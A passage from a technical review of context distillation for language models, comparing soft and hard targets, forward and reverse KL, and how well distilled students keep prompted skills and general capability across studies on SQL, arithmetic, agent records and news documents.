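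This equivalence holds only if the labels are sampled from the teacher's output distribution. Many developers instead use greedy decoding, in which the teacher always writes its most likely token. The label for this review would then always be "positive", and the student would learn to be certain of it, just as it would from the human label.

Sampling noise can itself do damage. Thinking Machines sampled answers to chat prompts from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. The average gradient is zero at the start because the targets come from the model's own distribution, yet the IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines' explanation is that each batch contains some tokens slightly too often and others too rarely, so every update moves the weights a little, and the stored answers then no longer come from the current model. If the target had been the full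 distribution, the first update would have been exactly zero.

Li and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of soft and hard targets. They taught a model a second set of facts while also training it on old prompts, with answers that a frozen copy had written beforehand. Using the same text, one version learned to match the copy's probabilities and the other trained on its tokens as hard labels. The copy had no extra context, so this tests soft targets rather than context distillation. The loss on the old facts rose by 0.085 with hard targets but fell by 0.006 with soft targets, and the model learned the new facts at least as well with soft targets as with hard ones. The model was small, with 219 million weights, and it fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

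On everyday instructions, the result held for one model but not another. On Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary left-to-right model, the loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.265 with hard targets and fell by 0.070 with soft ones. However, the teacher's text came from greedy decoding, which made the hard targets biased as well as noisy, so the gap would probably have been smaller with unbiased samples. On the 219-million-weight model, hard and soft targets did about equally well.

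A low loss on old prompts didn't always mean that the model kept the ability. Li and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B to solve school arithmetic problems, then to summarise and write creatively. Its arithmetic accuracy fell from 46% to 30% with no protection, and to 24% with soft matching on old prompts. With soft matching, 89% of its answers kept the required format, compared with fewer than 1% without protection. This may be because the format is the same in every answer, while the digits that decide whether a sum is right are only a few tokens among many. In a separate run with a model of 4 billion weights, soft matching preserved nearly all of the accuracy, with 74% of answers correct compared with 8% without it.

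### Softening a target that someone else wrote

Soft targets can also be made without a teacher that has examples in its prompt. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains on fixed answers written by stronger models, but replaces each hard target with the distribution closest to the original model's that gives the demonstrated token at least a minimum probability. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the first is the demonstrated token, with a minimum of 0.70. The target is then 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, which keeps the 3-to-2 ratio between the other two. If the original model already gives the demonstrated token more than the minimum, the target is the original distribution, and the gradient starts at zero.

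These are some of the scores, as the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Test | Model | Before training | Hard targets | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| Short programs | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8 | 59.3 | 75.7 |
| School science | Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1 | 82.4 | 97.4 |
| Calling software functions | Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 21.1 | 41.4 |
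| Working in a computer terminal | Qwen3-8B | 7.3 | 16.0 | 9.3 |

Both methods used the same training text and applied the loss throughout the answer. Hard targets seriously hurt performance on several tests, and soft targets avoided this damage. However, the model learned considerably more on the terminal tasks from hard targets. Jing and colleagues also report that the model trained on soft targets ended up about a tenth as far from the original model as the one trained on hard targets.

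Softness is probably only part of the explanation. Soft targets also reduce the gradient, and on Qwen2.5-7B Jing and colleagues set them to keep between 25% and 55% of the initial gradient on the demonstrated tokens. Another method, which keeps hard targets but selects training signals more carefully, scored 64.6 overall, close to their 65.9. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.5 and the original model 62.9.

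Another way to soften a target is to add a second loss. The gradient is always the student's distribution minus the target, so two forward-KL losses at the same position act like one loss with a blended target. Duan and colleagues gave equal weight to the human label and the teacher's distribution. In the worked example, this gives a target of 0.90, 0.075 and 0.025. This equal weighting gave the best accuracy on sentence pairs from unfamiliar sources, perhaps because human labels can correct the teacher's errors. But their accuracy estimates varied by around 15%, and their teacher had ten times as many weights as the student, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that teaches itself.

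The blending also suggests why a mild penalty for diverging from the original model may have so little effect. Suppose fine-tuning uses hard labels plus a forward KL to the original model with a weight of 0.1. If the original model gave the label token a probability of 0.50, the blended target is 1.05 divided by 1.1, or about 0.95, which is close to the hard label's 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning on documents left the damage to instruction following, mathematics and coding roughly unchanged. They argue that the divergence should be the main loss and the new knowledge should come from the teacher's context, so that a single target serves both learning and preservation.

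Shenfeld and colleagues compared fine-tuning on demonstrations with two ways of learning from text that their prompted teacher had written. One used the teacher's answers as hard targets, and the other matched its probabilities. Both taught the student to use software tools better than the demonstrations did. This suggests the teacher is a better source of targets than the demonstrations, but the comparison measured only the new skill.

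### The student copies the teacher's faults too

Whole-sequence matching preserves the behaviour of the prompted teacher, including any unwanted changes caused by the prompt. Askell and colleagues saw a small drop on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, when they put their example conversations in the prompt. The distilled model also showed a small drop, even without the conversations in its prompt. If the examples make the teacher worse at an unrelated task, and the training text includes that task, the student learns to do worse at it too, without having seen the examples.

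A loss over many positions gives the student more chances to copy the teacher's faults. A loss on the label alone could not have produced the stray openings like "Based on the text..." that Shenfeld and colleagues noticed, or the reasoning habits that Wang and colleagues blame for worse performance in mathematics and science. A developer can avoid some of this by removing the context from the teacher's prompt for unrelated text, as Pang and colleagues did with the questions their models were supposed to keep answering.

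### When only the first token carries a signal

The context often makes a difference at only one or two positions. Pang and colleagues ran into an extreme case because they trained on the student's own text. When asked where a certain author was born, the untrained student starts to give the answer. The teacher, which has been instructed to refuse, is much more likely to begin with "I'm sorry". But once several words of the answer are in place, even the teacher tends to continue it, so nearly all of the correction is at the first token.

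The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal here. For the reverse KL, $\sum_i Q(i) \ln \frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}$, raising the logit $z_k$ changes $Q(i)$ at the rate $Q(i)(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - Q(k))$. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = Q(k)\left[\ln \frac{Q(k)}{P(k)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\right].$$

The reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by $Q(k)$, so it does little to raise the probability of a token when that probability is close to zero under the student. The forward-KL gradient, $Q(k) - P(k)$, has no such factor and stays close to $-P(k)$ for such a token.

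Suppose the student assigns probability 0.001 to the first word of a refusal and 0.999 to the first word of the answer, while the teacher assigns them 0.90 and 0.10. The gradient on the refusal's logit is −0.899 under forward KL and −0.009 under reverse KL, about a hundred times smaller. Reverse KL can therefore leave the student with very little to learn from if the two distributions differ this way at only one position, though the student may still learn from the rest of the response if they differ at many.

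The experimental results match the derivation. Pang and colleagues measured how much of the forbidden answers the trained models still reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a teacher whose objections faded after the first tokens, reverse KL left this score at 0.74 for Llama2-7B and 0.55 for Qwen3-8B, while forward KL lowered it to 0.04 and 0.003. They then trained the teacher briefly on invented examples until it objected throughout the answer. With that teacher, both forward and reverse KL reached about 0.003 on both models.

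Label-token matching uses only one position, so the same problem could arise with worked examples. A student that gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 would not have this problem, but one whose prompt doesn't indicate that a label should follow might give it 0.001 and would then learn very slowly under reverse KL. Using forward KL or briefly stating the task in the student's prompt would avoid this.

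### Has anyone compared the two losses directly?

No published study seems to have distilled the same worked examples with a label-only loss and a whole-sequence loss and then tested the model's general capability. Upadhayaya and colleagues say their small trainable adapter helped prevent catastrophic forgetting, but they tested only the task they trained on and a harder variant of it. Duan and colleagues tested only sentence pairs. Li and colleagues and Jing and colleagues both compared soft and hard targets, but they kept the positions the same, and their models had no context to distil.

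*LEAF-OPD* comes closest to testing this directly, using a refusal instruction as the context. The questions came from TOFU, a set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Pang and colleagues first taught the models all the answers, then trained them to refuse questions about 1% of these authors. In one variant, they had the student generate only the first token of each response and applied the loss to that token. This variant used the teacher whose objections fade, so the fair comparison is with whole-response training from the same teacher. Retained knowledge is a combined score, also from 0 to 1, for questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world.

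| Loss applied to | KL | Llama2-7B: overlap with forbidden answers | Llama2-7B: retained knowledge | Qwen3-8B: overlap with forbidden answers | Qwen3-8B: retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | 0.985 | 0.624 | 0.933 | 0.635 |
| whole response | forward | 0.039 | 0.630 | 0.003 | 0.542 |
| first token | forward | 0.449 | 0.622 | 0.288 | 0.642 |
| whole response | reverse | 0.736 | 0.633 | 0.554 | 0.552 |
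| first token | reverse | 0.917 | 0.626 | 0.270 | 0.642 |

On Llama2-7B, the choice of positions made almost no difference to retained knowledge. On Qwen3-8B, the whole-response loss preserved less than the first-token loss, the opposite of what the argument for it predicts. With forward KL, the first-token student still reproduced much more of the forbidden answers, so it may have retained more because it learned less. This can't explain the reverse KL result, where the first-token student both refused better and retained more.

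The quality of the teacher seems to have mattered more than the number of positions. With the teacher that objected throughout, whole-response training on Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap to 0.003 and kept retained knowledge between 0.634 and 0.642, about as high as in the first-token runs. But that student also started from the extra round of training on invented examples, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the teacher's effect.

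The test has other limits. Pang and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and the retained-knowledge score covers factual questions, not mathematics, coding or following instructions. They also trained on questions about the remaining authors, which make up part of that score. The first token of a refusal determines what kind of response follows, whereas a film review's label is the entire answer. The Qwen3-8B result is evidence against assuming that a loss on more positions always preserves more, but it doesn't show that label-token matching is safer in general.

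## How much of what the examples taught does the student keep?

Judging a distilled student takes three scores: the student's before training, the student's after training, and the teacher's with the examples in its prompt. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, combine them into the share of the in-context gain that the student keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

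If examples in the prompt raise a model's score from 40% to 80%, and the student reaches 70% without them, it has kept 75% of the gain. A share above 100% means that the student outscores its teacher. When the examples helped only a little, small score differences change this share a lot. In one text game that Gou and colleagues used, the in-context gain was only 5 points, so a difference of 1.7 points between two versions of their method moved the share from 38% to 72%.

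### Learning SQL from four or eight examples

The SQL experiment that Snell and colleagues ran in 2022 is still one of the clearest tests with worked examples. It used SPIDER, a collection of databases with English questions and the SQL queries that answer them. For each database, the experiment used eight randomly chosen question-and-query pairs as examples and the remaining questions as the test. The model, InCoder, had 6.7 billion weights and was trained on program code. Its answer counted as correct only if every part of the query matched the reference query, in any order.

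They also fine-tuned the model directly on the same four or eight pairs, a method they call direct gradient descent. The last two rows show the result of applying the formula above to their scores.

| | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the examples in its prompt | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Student before distillation | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Student after distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Direct gradient descent | 13.4% | 18.9% |
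| Share kept by distillation | 80% | 99% |
| Share kept by gradient descent | 48% | 67% |

The untrained student scores only 0.3% because its prompt contains just a description of the database and a question, with little to indicate the form of the answer. Some of the improvement after distillation must therefore come from learning to reply with a query in the right format. Gradient descent can also teach the format, but it still scored about 9 points lower than distillation with both four and eight examples.

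Both methods had the same number of human-written queries, but distillation had far more training text because the student also trained on questions the teacher had made up, with the teacher's predictions as targets. Gradient descent had only the four or eight original questions. The experiment shows that a few labelled examples produce better results through distillation than through gradient descent on those examples alone, but it doesn't show that the teacher's predictions are better targets than correct queries for the same made-up questions would be.

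Doubling the number of examples improved the student's score by 5.8 points and the teacher's by only 0.5, so a better teacher can't explain most of the student's improvement. The additional examples may have made the practice questions more varied or the teacher's predictions more consistent, but Snell and colleagues don't separate these possibilities.

A further experiment tested simultaneous distillation on four databases whose long descriptions left no room for all eight examples in one prompt. The teacher's prompt held a different set of four examples each time. The student also kept four examples in its prompt, the most that ordinary prompting could have used. Its accuracy rose from 14.2% to 16.2%, with margins of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. If those margins are standard errors, the gain is about twice its uncertainty, which is encouraging but rather thin evidence from four databases.

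Snell and colleagues ran a broader test on Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks. The teacher was a model with 11 billion weights that they had already trained to follow instructions. Its prompt described the task and gave two good and two bad examples, while the student saw only the raw input. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order. The teacher averaged 43.4 over ten tasks. Distillation raised the student's average from 9.0 to 34.7, which closed 75% of the gap to the teacher.

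This result mixes the effect of the examples with that of the written description. Snell and colleagues also didn't choose the ten tasks at random. They picked five on which explanations helped the teacher most and five on which explanations helped little.

### Yes-or-no answers from small models

In 2024, two groups at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried distillation on pairs of sentences, using small OPT models. Upadhayaya and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. With 16 examples in the teacher's prompt, the student scored within 10 points of the teacher for every combination of model and dataset.

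The teachers scored only between 41% and 66% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would average 50%, so a student could come close to most of them without having learned anything. The main results also leave out the student's accuracy before training, which is needed to calculate the share it kept of what the examples taught. Each run used only 100 test pairs per dataset, few enough that chance alone could shift a score by 5 points. The students did worse than fine-tuned models in earlier published work, though those models were trained with more data and computation.

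Duan and colleagues distilled a teacher with 1.3 billion weights into a student with 125 million. On sentence pairs from familiar sources, prompting with four examples reached about 90% accuracy, while the distilled student stayed near 60%, about the same as the untrained model. On pairs from unfamiliar sources, the student scored 60% to 65%, while both prompting and fine-tuning fluctuated between 40% and 50%.

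The advantage on unfamiliar sources is doubtful. Duan and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on pairs from those sources, and half of the student's loss came from the true labels, so the advantage can't be attributed to the teacher alone. Their 90% accuracy for prompting is also hard to reconcile with the 55% that Upadhayaya and colleagues got on the same collection of sentence pairs from an OPT model with 125 million weights, even with sixteen examples.

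In a later paper, *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) used the same model as teacher and student. They trained 1-billion-weight Llama models on a handful of examples, either school arithmetic problems with written solutions or sentences from film reviews with one-word labels. For each training input, the teacher's prompt contained the other examples in the set. The table shows accuracy on new inputs.

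| Method | Arithmetic, 4 examples | Film reviews, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 36.1% | 55.9% |

Distillation recovered everything the prompt provided on arithmetic, but did little better than guessing on film reviews. This difference may be mostly due to the number of training targets. A written solution supplies a target at every token, up to 200 of them, while a film review supplies one only at its label, so eight reviews gave the student just eight positions to learn from.

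The film review student did pick up some of the teacher's caution. Mishra and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The gap was 0.10 for the prompted model, 0.16 for the distilled student and 0.38 for the fine-tuned one. A model can thus inherit a teacher's level of confidence but little of its accuracy.

### Distilling an agent's past attempts

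By 2026 researchers were distilling much longer contexts. Gou and colleagues worked with agents, which are models that run commands or edit files step by step and see the result of each step. The contexts they distilled were records of an agent's own attempts at a task, rather than examples worked by a human. A record typically had 60 to 600 steps and more than 80,000 tokens.

Experience Distillation starts by letting a model attempt the same task several times with its earlier attempts in the prompt. For each recorded step, a frozen teacher is given what the model could see at the time, along with a condensed version of the whole record, and writes what it would do next. The student learns to make the same decision without the record. The task doesn't have to be run again, because the teacher moves on to the next recorded step whatever it chose.

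Gou and colleagues tested this on 749 programming tasks and six text-adventure games. They fine-tuned another copy of the model directly on the recorded attempts.

| | Programming tasks solved | Average game score | Share kept, programming | Share kept, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on the experience | 8.0% | 17.8 | 3.8% | −2.6% |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 | 64.8% | 93.4% |
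| Experience in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 | 100% | 100% |

The gap between distillation and fine-tuning is very large, but fine-tuning had much worse training data here than on SPIDER. The SPIDER examples were all correct queries, whereas an agent's record includes its dead ends and failed repairs, which fine-tuning also makes more likely. A teacher that has read the whole record can avoid repeating them. The 3.8% therefore fairly measures what happens when a model imitates its own trial and error, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

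The test tasks were also the ones the model had practised on. On 494 other programming tasks, distillation raised the success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%. The improvement was about the same whether or not the model had practised on the same code or software libraries, so the student had learned something generally useful. But the gain on the practised tasks was 46 points, so most of it must be specific to those tasks.

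Gou and colleagues trained the student on tokens sampled from the teacher, so their main result doesn't depend on matching the teacher's full probabilities. When they compared the two methods on the games, the student kept an average of 84% of the gain with sampled tokens and 82% with full probabilities. Full probabilities did better on one game, *Detective*, and slightly worse on the rest. For learning the new skill, at least, they brought no clear benefit once the teacher had written enough text.

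### When correct answers are plentiful

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches more than distillation. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using training problems that each came with a reference answer. Fine-tuning used that answer as its target, while distillation put it in the teacher's prompt. Across more than 1,200 runs with two models, of 3 and 7 billion weights, fine-tuning improved accuracy the most on most tasks, but it also reduced the model's general capability more than distillation did.

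Three of the five tasks refined things the models could already do: calling software tools, answering chemistry questions and working out positions on a grid. The other two contradicted what the models had learned. One rotated the compass directions, and the other wrote all numbers in base nine, so that 153 − 140 equals 12 in decimal notation, not 13. The problems never mention these rules, so the models had to infer them from the reference answers.

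The SPIDER result and this one may be compatible. Four SQL examples give fine-tuning few targets, while distillation creates more by having the teacher respond to new questions. When every problem comes with a correct answer, fine-tuning has plenty of targets, and they are free of the teacher's mistakes. Zuin and colleagues also tried a wider range of learning rates for fine-tuning than for distillation, which may explain part of fine-tuning's lead.

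Zuin and colleagues took their tool-use and chemistry tasks from Shenfeld and colleagues, but their results seem to conflict with that earlier work, in which distilled students learned to use software tools better than students trained on demonstrations. The two results suggest that how well a researcher tunes the baseline can affect which method seems to learn more.

### Does the student reach its answers in the same way?

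A student might give the same answers as its teacher on the training inputs but compute them differently. If so, the two could give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. To look for differences in computation, Mishra and colleagues compared the student's and teacher's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. They focused on the output of self-attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.

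Mishra and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it answered 100 test questions with examples in its prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples and recorded its activations again without the examples in the prompt. The activations were fairly similar in the layers near the input and output, but differed in the middle layers, where they expect a prompted model identifies the task its examples demonstrate.

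The models in this finding were fine-tuned on correct answers, so their full output distributions had no particular reason to match the prompted model's. The finding supports the suspicion that similar answers can come from different computation, but it isn't direct evidence that a student whose output distribution closely matches its teacher's computes differently from the teacher.

Mishra and colleagues then used the activations as targets. Their method, IA2, trains the model without examples to reproduce the activations it had with them, by reducing the squared difference at each token of the answer. A second stage fine-tunes it on the correct answers. These are the results for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model with four examples:

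| Method | Film reviews | School arithmetic | Algebra | Written science answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 85.4% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.2% | 70.9% | 50.4% | 35.0% |
| Matching activations only | 82.7% | 77.4% | 47.8% | 6.9% |
| Matching activations, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 73.6% | 55.3% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning worked better on all four tasks when the model was first trained on activations. On film reviews, training on activations alone brought the model within 3 points of its prompted accuracy, although this stage never used the reviews' correct labels as direct targets. But on science questions, the model scored 6.9% after the same stage, below the 15.4% it scored with no training and no examples. This result varied widely between runs, but it shows that closely matching the prompted model's activations doesn't guarantee good answers,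 since a small error in the activations can still change which token is most likely.

Across the experiments, models whose activations were closer to the prompted model's were better calibrated. The closest matches were not the most accurate, because the prompted model is sometimes wrong and a perfect imitation would repeat its errors.

Mishra and colleagues also examined which directions in weight space each method had changed. Fine-tuning alone produced changes almost unrelated to those from activation matching, while the two-stage method shared about 39% of its directions with activation matching alone. They conclude that fine-tuning can hardly reach these solutions by itself. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the two-stage models started from the activation-matched weights, which made some overlap inevitable, and because two small sets of directions in a very large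 space usually have almost nothing in common.

Research on a related method also points to the deeper layers. Some researchers train a second network to convert any context directly into a change to the model's weights, instead of training a student separately for each context. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues, called SADA, that investigated failures of this approach. When the modified model answered incorrectly, its activations in the deep layers tended to diverge from those of a model with the full context in its prompt. Gao and colleagues call this hidden-state collapse. The pattern might help detect failures, but the divergence may not cause them, because a poor change to the weights could produce both the divergence and the wrong answer.

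### What limits the student?

The student usually learns no more than the teacher learns from its prompt. When Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of why the example answers were right or wrong, the student tended to gain more on tasks where the explanations helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75 over ten tasks. There are exceptions, such as the students of Ye and colleagues that outscored their prompted teachers.

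Small models often make poor teachers because they learn little from examples in their prompts. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) gives this as one reason for bad results on science questions when the teacher's prompt included demonstrations. It also notes that the teacher's predictions can depend on details of the demonstrations, which the student never sees.

A good teacher is of limited use if the training inputs miss much of the task. Gou and colleagues kept the recorded attempts fixed and varied how many times the teacher went through each one writing new decisions. Increasing this from 1 pass to 16 raised the share the student kept on programming tasks from 32% to 65%. At 16 passes, the teacher had written about 172 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the attempts contained. Upadhayaya and colleagues trained on only 32 inputs, but they report that several of their larger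 models passed 70% on a few tasks in early trials with 128 inputs.

More text doesn't help if it describes situations that wouldn't arise. In a variant of Experience Distillation, a language model simulated the game's replies so that the teacher could play on from a recorded position. On *Detective*, the student kept 87% of the gain when the teacher made a single decision at each recorded position. This fell to 68% with two decisions and a simulated reply between them, and to 19% with simulated games of up to 100 decisions. The simulator's mistakes had accumulated, so the student was learning from situations that don't occur in the real game.

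The student also keeps less if training never reaches the situations in which the context matters. Gou and colleagues had the student play while the teacher corrected it, with the reverse KL as the loss, and the student kept only 9% of the gain on one game and 0.4% on another. When it was trained on decisions written by the teacher, it kept 97% and 98%. They suspect that the student rarely got far enough to need what the teacher knew. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* reports a similar problem. When none of the student's attempts succeeded, training on its own text brought only marginal improvement, while training on text from elsewhere still improved it a good deal. Longer answers also took more training to learn.

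A task's inputs are easiest to cover when a rule can generate them. For addition, Snell and colleagues drew random sums with up to eight digits. A small T5 model, with under 100 million weights, learned to answer 95% correctly without writing out the working, while its teacher got 93% by writing it out. Fine-tuning on the same data reached 72% when the model learned the working first and the direct answers afterwards, and 61% when it learned both together.

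The effect of the student's capacity is harder to isolate. Mishra and colleagues trained only small LoRA adapters and suspect that these couldn't hold everything the longer examples conveyed, which would explain why prompting stayed ahead on algebra. They expect larger adapters to help but didn't test this. On algebra, the two-stage method trailed prompting by 9.9 points with two examples but only 2.7 with eight. If the adapters were too small, the gap should have widened with more examples, so a shortage of training data seems at least as likely an explanation.

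Capacity probably matters more for very long contexts. According to *Internalizer*, some earlier systems compress a context of any length into an adapter of fixed size. *Internalizer* instead enlarges the adapter with each new piece of context, so a longer text gets more weights.

A larger student doesn't necessarily keep more. When Snell and colleagues distilled addition into their 11-billion-weight model, its accuracy on eight-digit sums rose from 1% to only 17%, compared with 95% for the tiny T5 model. But the large model also had a different teacher and trained on 10,000 addition examples mixed with more than 65,000 from other tasks. Some of the skill carried over to simple word problems, such as counting two people's turkeys, where the large model's accuracy rose from 17% to 30%.

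## How much general capability survives training on text the student did not write?

Several of the studies that measured what a student learned from worked examples did not measure what it lost. Bhargava and colleagues measured both, using off-policy training, in which the text comes from a corpus or the teacher. They used six benchmarks: two of arithmetic word problems, two of school science questions, one of common-sense questions and one of short programs. For each benchmark, they put worked examples with step-by-step reasoning in the prompt of a Llama 3 model and distilled them into a LoRA adapter. Each of the six resulting students was within 1.4% of the prompted model's accuracy on its own benchmark. On the other benchmarks, the students' accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

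That is a small loss, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Bhargava and colleagues put the new benchmark's own worked examples in the prompt, so a student that had forgotten how to answer without them could still have scored well. Six of the 36 evaluations they count must also be of students on their own benchmarks, since there were six students and six benchmarks. They report no fine-tuned model for comparison, and they call the evidence preliminary. They also say some loss is to be expected, because a student distilled from science examples behaves as if those examples were still in its prompt, where they would distract it from arithmetic.

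Each of those students absorbed a single set of examples. The same researchers tested distilling one context after another only in a small experiment, using two news items about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder. The original model scored 5% on 20 questions about the news. It scored 57.5% after they distilled the second item alone, and 77.5% after they distilled the first and then the second, close to the 80% it reached with both in the prompt. So the second round can't have erased the first. They also noticed side effects that a benchmark would miss. Models that had only partly absorbed a fact sometimes made up related details, and some brought up recently learned news without being asked.

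Longer sequences are riskier. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) warns that writing one context after another into the same weights can cause severe forgetting, and argues that even perfect distillation would have a cost. Let $P_0$ be the original model and $P_1$ the student after the first context $c_1$, so that $P_1(y \mid q) = P_0(y \mid q, c_1)$ for any query $q$. If $P_1$ then acts as the teacher with $c_2$ in its prompt, and handles the new context as the original model would, the next student satisfies

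$$P_2(y \mid q) = P_0(y \mid q, c_1, c_2).$$

After fifty rounds of distillation, the student would answer every query as though all fifty contexts were in its prompt, most of them irrelevant. Language models tend to do worse with long, cluttered prompts, and this student would have the same weakness.

### How much of the credit belongs to replay?

Snell and colleagues report one of the earliest signs that a distilled student can keep its other abilities. While their 11-billion-parameter model was learning to add without writing out the steps, its score on Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, went from 57 to 58. The teacher's and student's prompts both described the addition task and gave two examples, but only the teacher's examples showed the steps.

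This result is weak evidence that distillation alone preserves general capability. To stop the student from forgetting how to learn from examples in its prompt, Snell and colleagues mixed 65,536 examples from Natural Instructions into the 10,000 distillation examples. About 87% of the training examples were therefore replay, drawn from the same collection they used to check for forgetting. The mixture added a skill with no visible loss of capability, but they don't report a run without replay, so distillation alone could have done anything from no damage to a great deal.

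In a later experiment with documents as the context, Kujanpää, Valpola and Ilin (2024, *Knowledge Injection via Prompt Distillation*) varied the loss and the replay separately. They taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of about 200 passages at a time, taken from Wikipedia, newspaper articles, Reddit posts or product reviews. The model wrote questions about each passage and then answered them with the passage in its prompt. One student learned to match the teacher's probabilities throughout the answers. Another trained on written answers as hard targets, with the same questions, learning rate and adapter size.

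They tested the students on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, the set of exam-style questions:

| Training | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| Hard targets | 31.9% |
| Soft targets | 34.0% |
| Soft targets with replay | 37.2% |
| Soft targets with replay, more questions and a single pass | 37.9% |

Soft targets reduced the loss from 6.4 points to 4.3, and adding replay reduced it to 1.1, so replay helped more in this experiment. The replay data came from Tülu 3, an open dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. In the last row, the model that wrote the questions also changed, so we can't tell from that row which of the changes helped.

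The student trained on soft targets kept more of its general capability and also learned more about the passages. Averaged over the four kinds of passage, it answered 88.4% of questions about them correctly, compared with 80.7% for the student trained on hard targets and 35.6% for the original model.

The two students differed in their training answers as well as in whether their targets were soft or hard. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled the answers for distillation at a temperature of 1.5, dividing every logit by 1.5 before computing the probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A strange answer does little harm in distillation, because the sampled tokens aren't used as targets. They sampled the answers for hard-target training at 0.25, since there the student learns to reproduce the sampled tokens themselves. Choosing a temperature to suit each method is a fair way to compare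 the methods, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of soft targets.

### Tying the new behaviour to a cue

A cue in the student's prompt, such as "Label this review", can also protect the student's other behaviour, but only if the training data makes the student depend on the cue.

When Snell and colleagues used numbers as cues for four tasks, the student largely ignored them until the researchers mixed the inputs, so that the same tweet appeared with all four numbers and had a different target each time. The drop in average accuracy under a wrong number, from 61% to 16%, hides large differences between the tasks:

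| Task | Separate inputs: right number | Separate inputs: wrong number | Mixed inputs: right number | Mixed inputs: wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 77% | 85% | 76% | 18% |
| Type of conversation | 34% | 29% | 47% | 0% |
| Questions about tweets | 61% | 31% | 63% | 0% |
| Story titles | 98% | 97% | 94% | 44% |

Mixing the inputs barely reduced performance when the number was right, and on two tasks it prevented the behaviour when the number was wrong. The cue seems to have worked less well for story titles, where the figure was 44%, though a student doing another task could also match the expected answer by chance if both tasks use the same answer words.

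Snell and colleagues measured only these four tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a cue protects mathematics or coding. But it suggests how to build the training data. For the film reviews, a developer could include the same reviews with other requests, such as "Translate this review", and leave the labelled examples out of the teacher's prompt for those requests. Only the request would then indicate when the student should produce a label.

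A cue can't help if the teacher itself applies the context too widely. Snell and colleagues ran into this when they used distillation to change single facts. The teacher's prompt stated the new fact, gave instructions to leave other facts alone and included three demonstrations. If the new fact were that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a neighbouring question might ask where the Louvre is, since the answer should still be Paris. They scored how often a model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one:

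| | Changed fact, reworded | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 34% | 80% |
| Teacher | 73% | 58% |
| Student after distillation | 79% | 48% |

The student's accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 32 points, and the prompted teacher's accuracy had already fallen by 22. GPT-3, a larger model, scored 75% on neighbouring facts with the same prompt, so a better teacher might have avoided most of the damage. Snell and colleagues couldn't distil GPT-3 to test this, and they changed only 34 facts.

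### Teaching a model the news

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested general capability much more broadly, again with documents as the context. In their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), only the teacher sees the text before each chosen sentence. They chose five sentences from each document, always including the last.

Suppose an article begins by reporting that the footballer Ana Ruiz has left Madrid for Lisbon, and a later sentence reads "Ruiz will play her first match in Lisbon in May." The student, which doesn't have the opening in its context, is likely to predict Madrid after "her first match in". The teacher does have the opening and predicts Lisbon, so training shifts the student's probability to Lisbon. The two already mostly agree on the words "her first match", so training changes little there. The opening doesn't give the month of the match, so the teacher spreads its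 probability over several months. Fine-tuning on the article would instead train the student to predict every word exactly as written, including "May". With DiSC, the student can learn the month only from a later sentence, when "May" is in the teacher's context.

Four models with 3 to 8 billion weights were trained on two collections of documents. The Knowledge Update Playground (KUP) has 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what the models had already learned, and BioASQ has 3,226 biomedical documents. On KUP's 500 four-way multiple-choice questions, three of the four models initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong options include outdated facts, which a model that hasn't been trained on the stories will tend to choose.

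For general capability they used seven tests: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HumanEval, a hard version of MATH, and two collections of reasoning problems called Big-Bench Hard and MuSR. These are some of the results for Qwen-2.5-7B after training on KUP:

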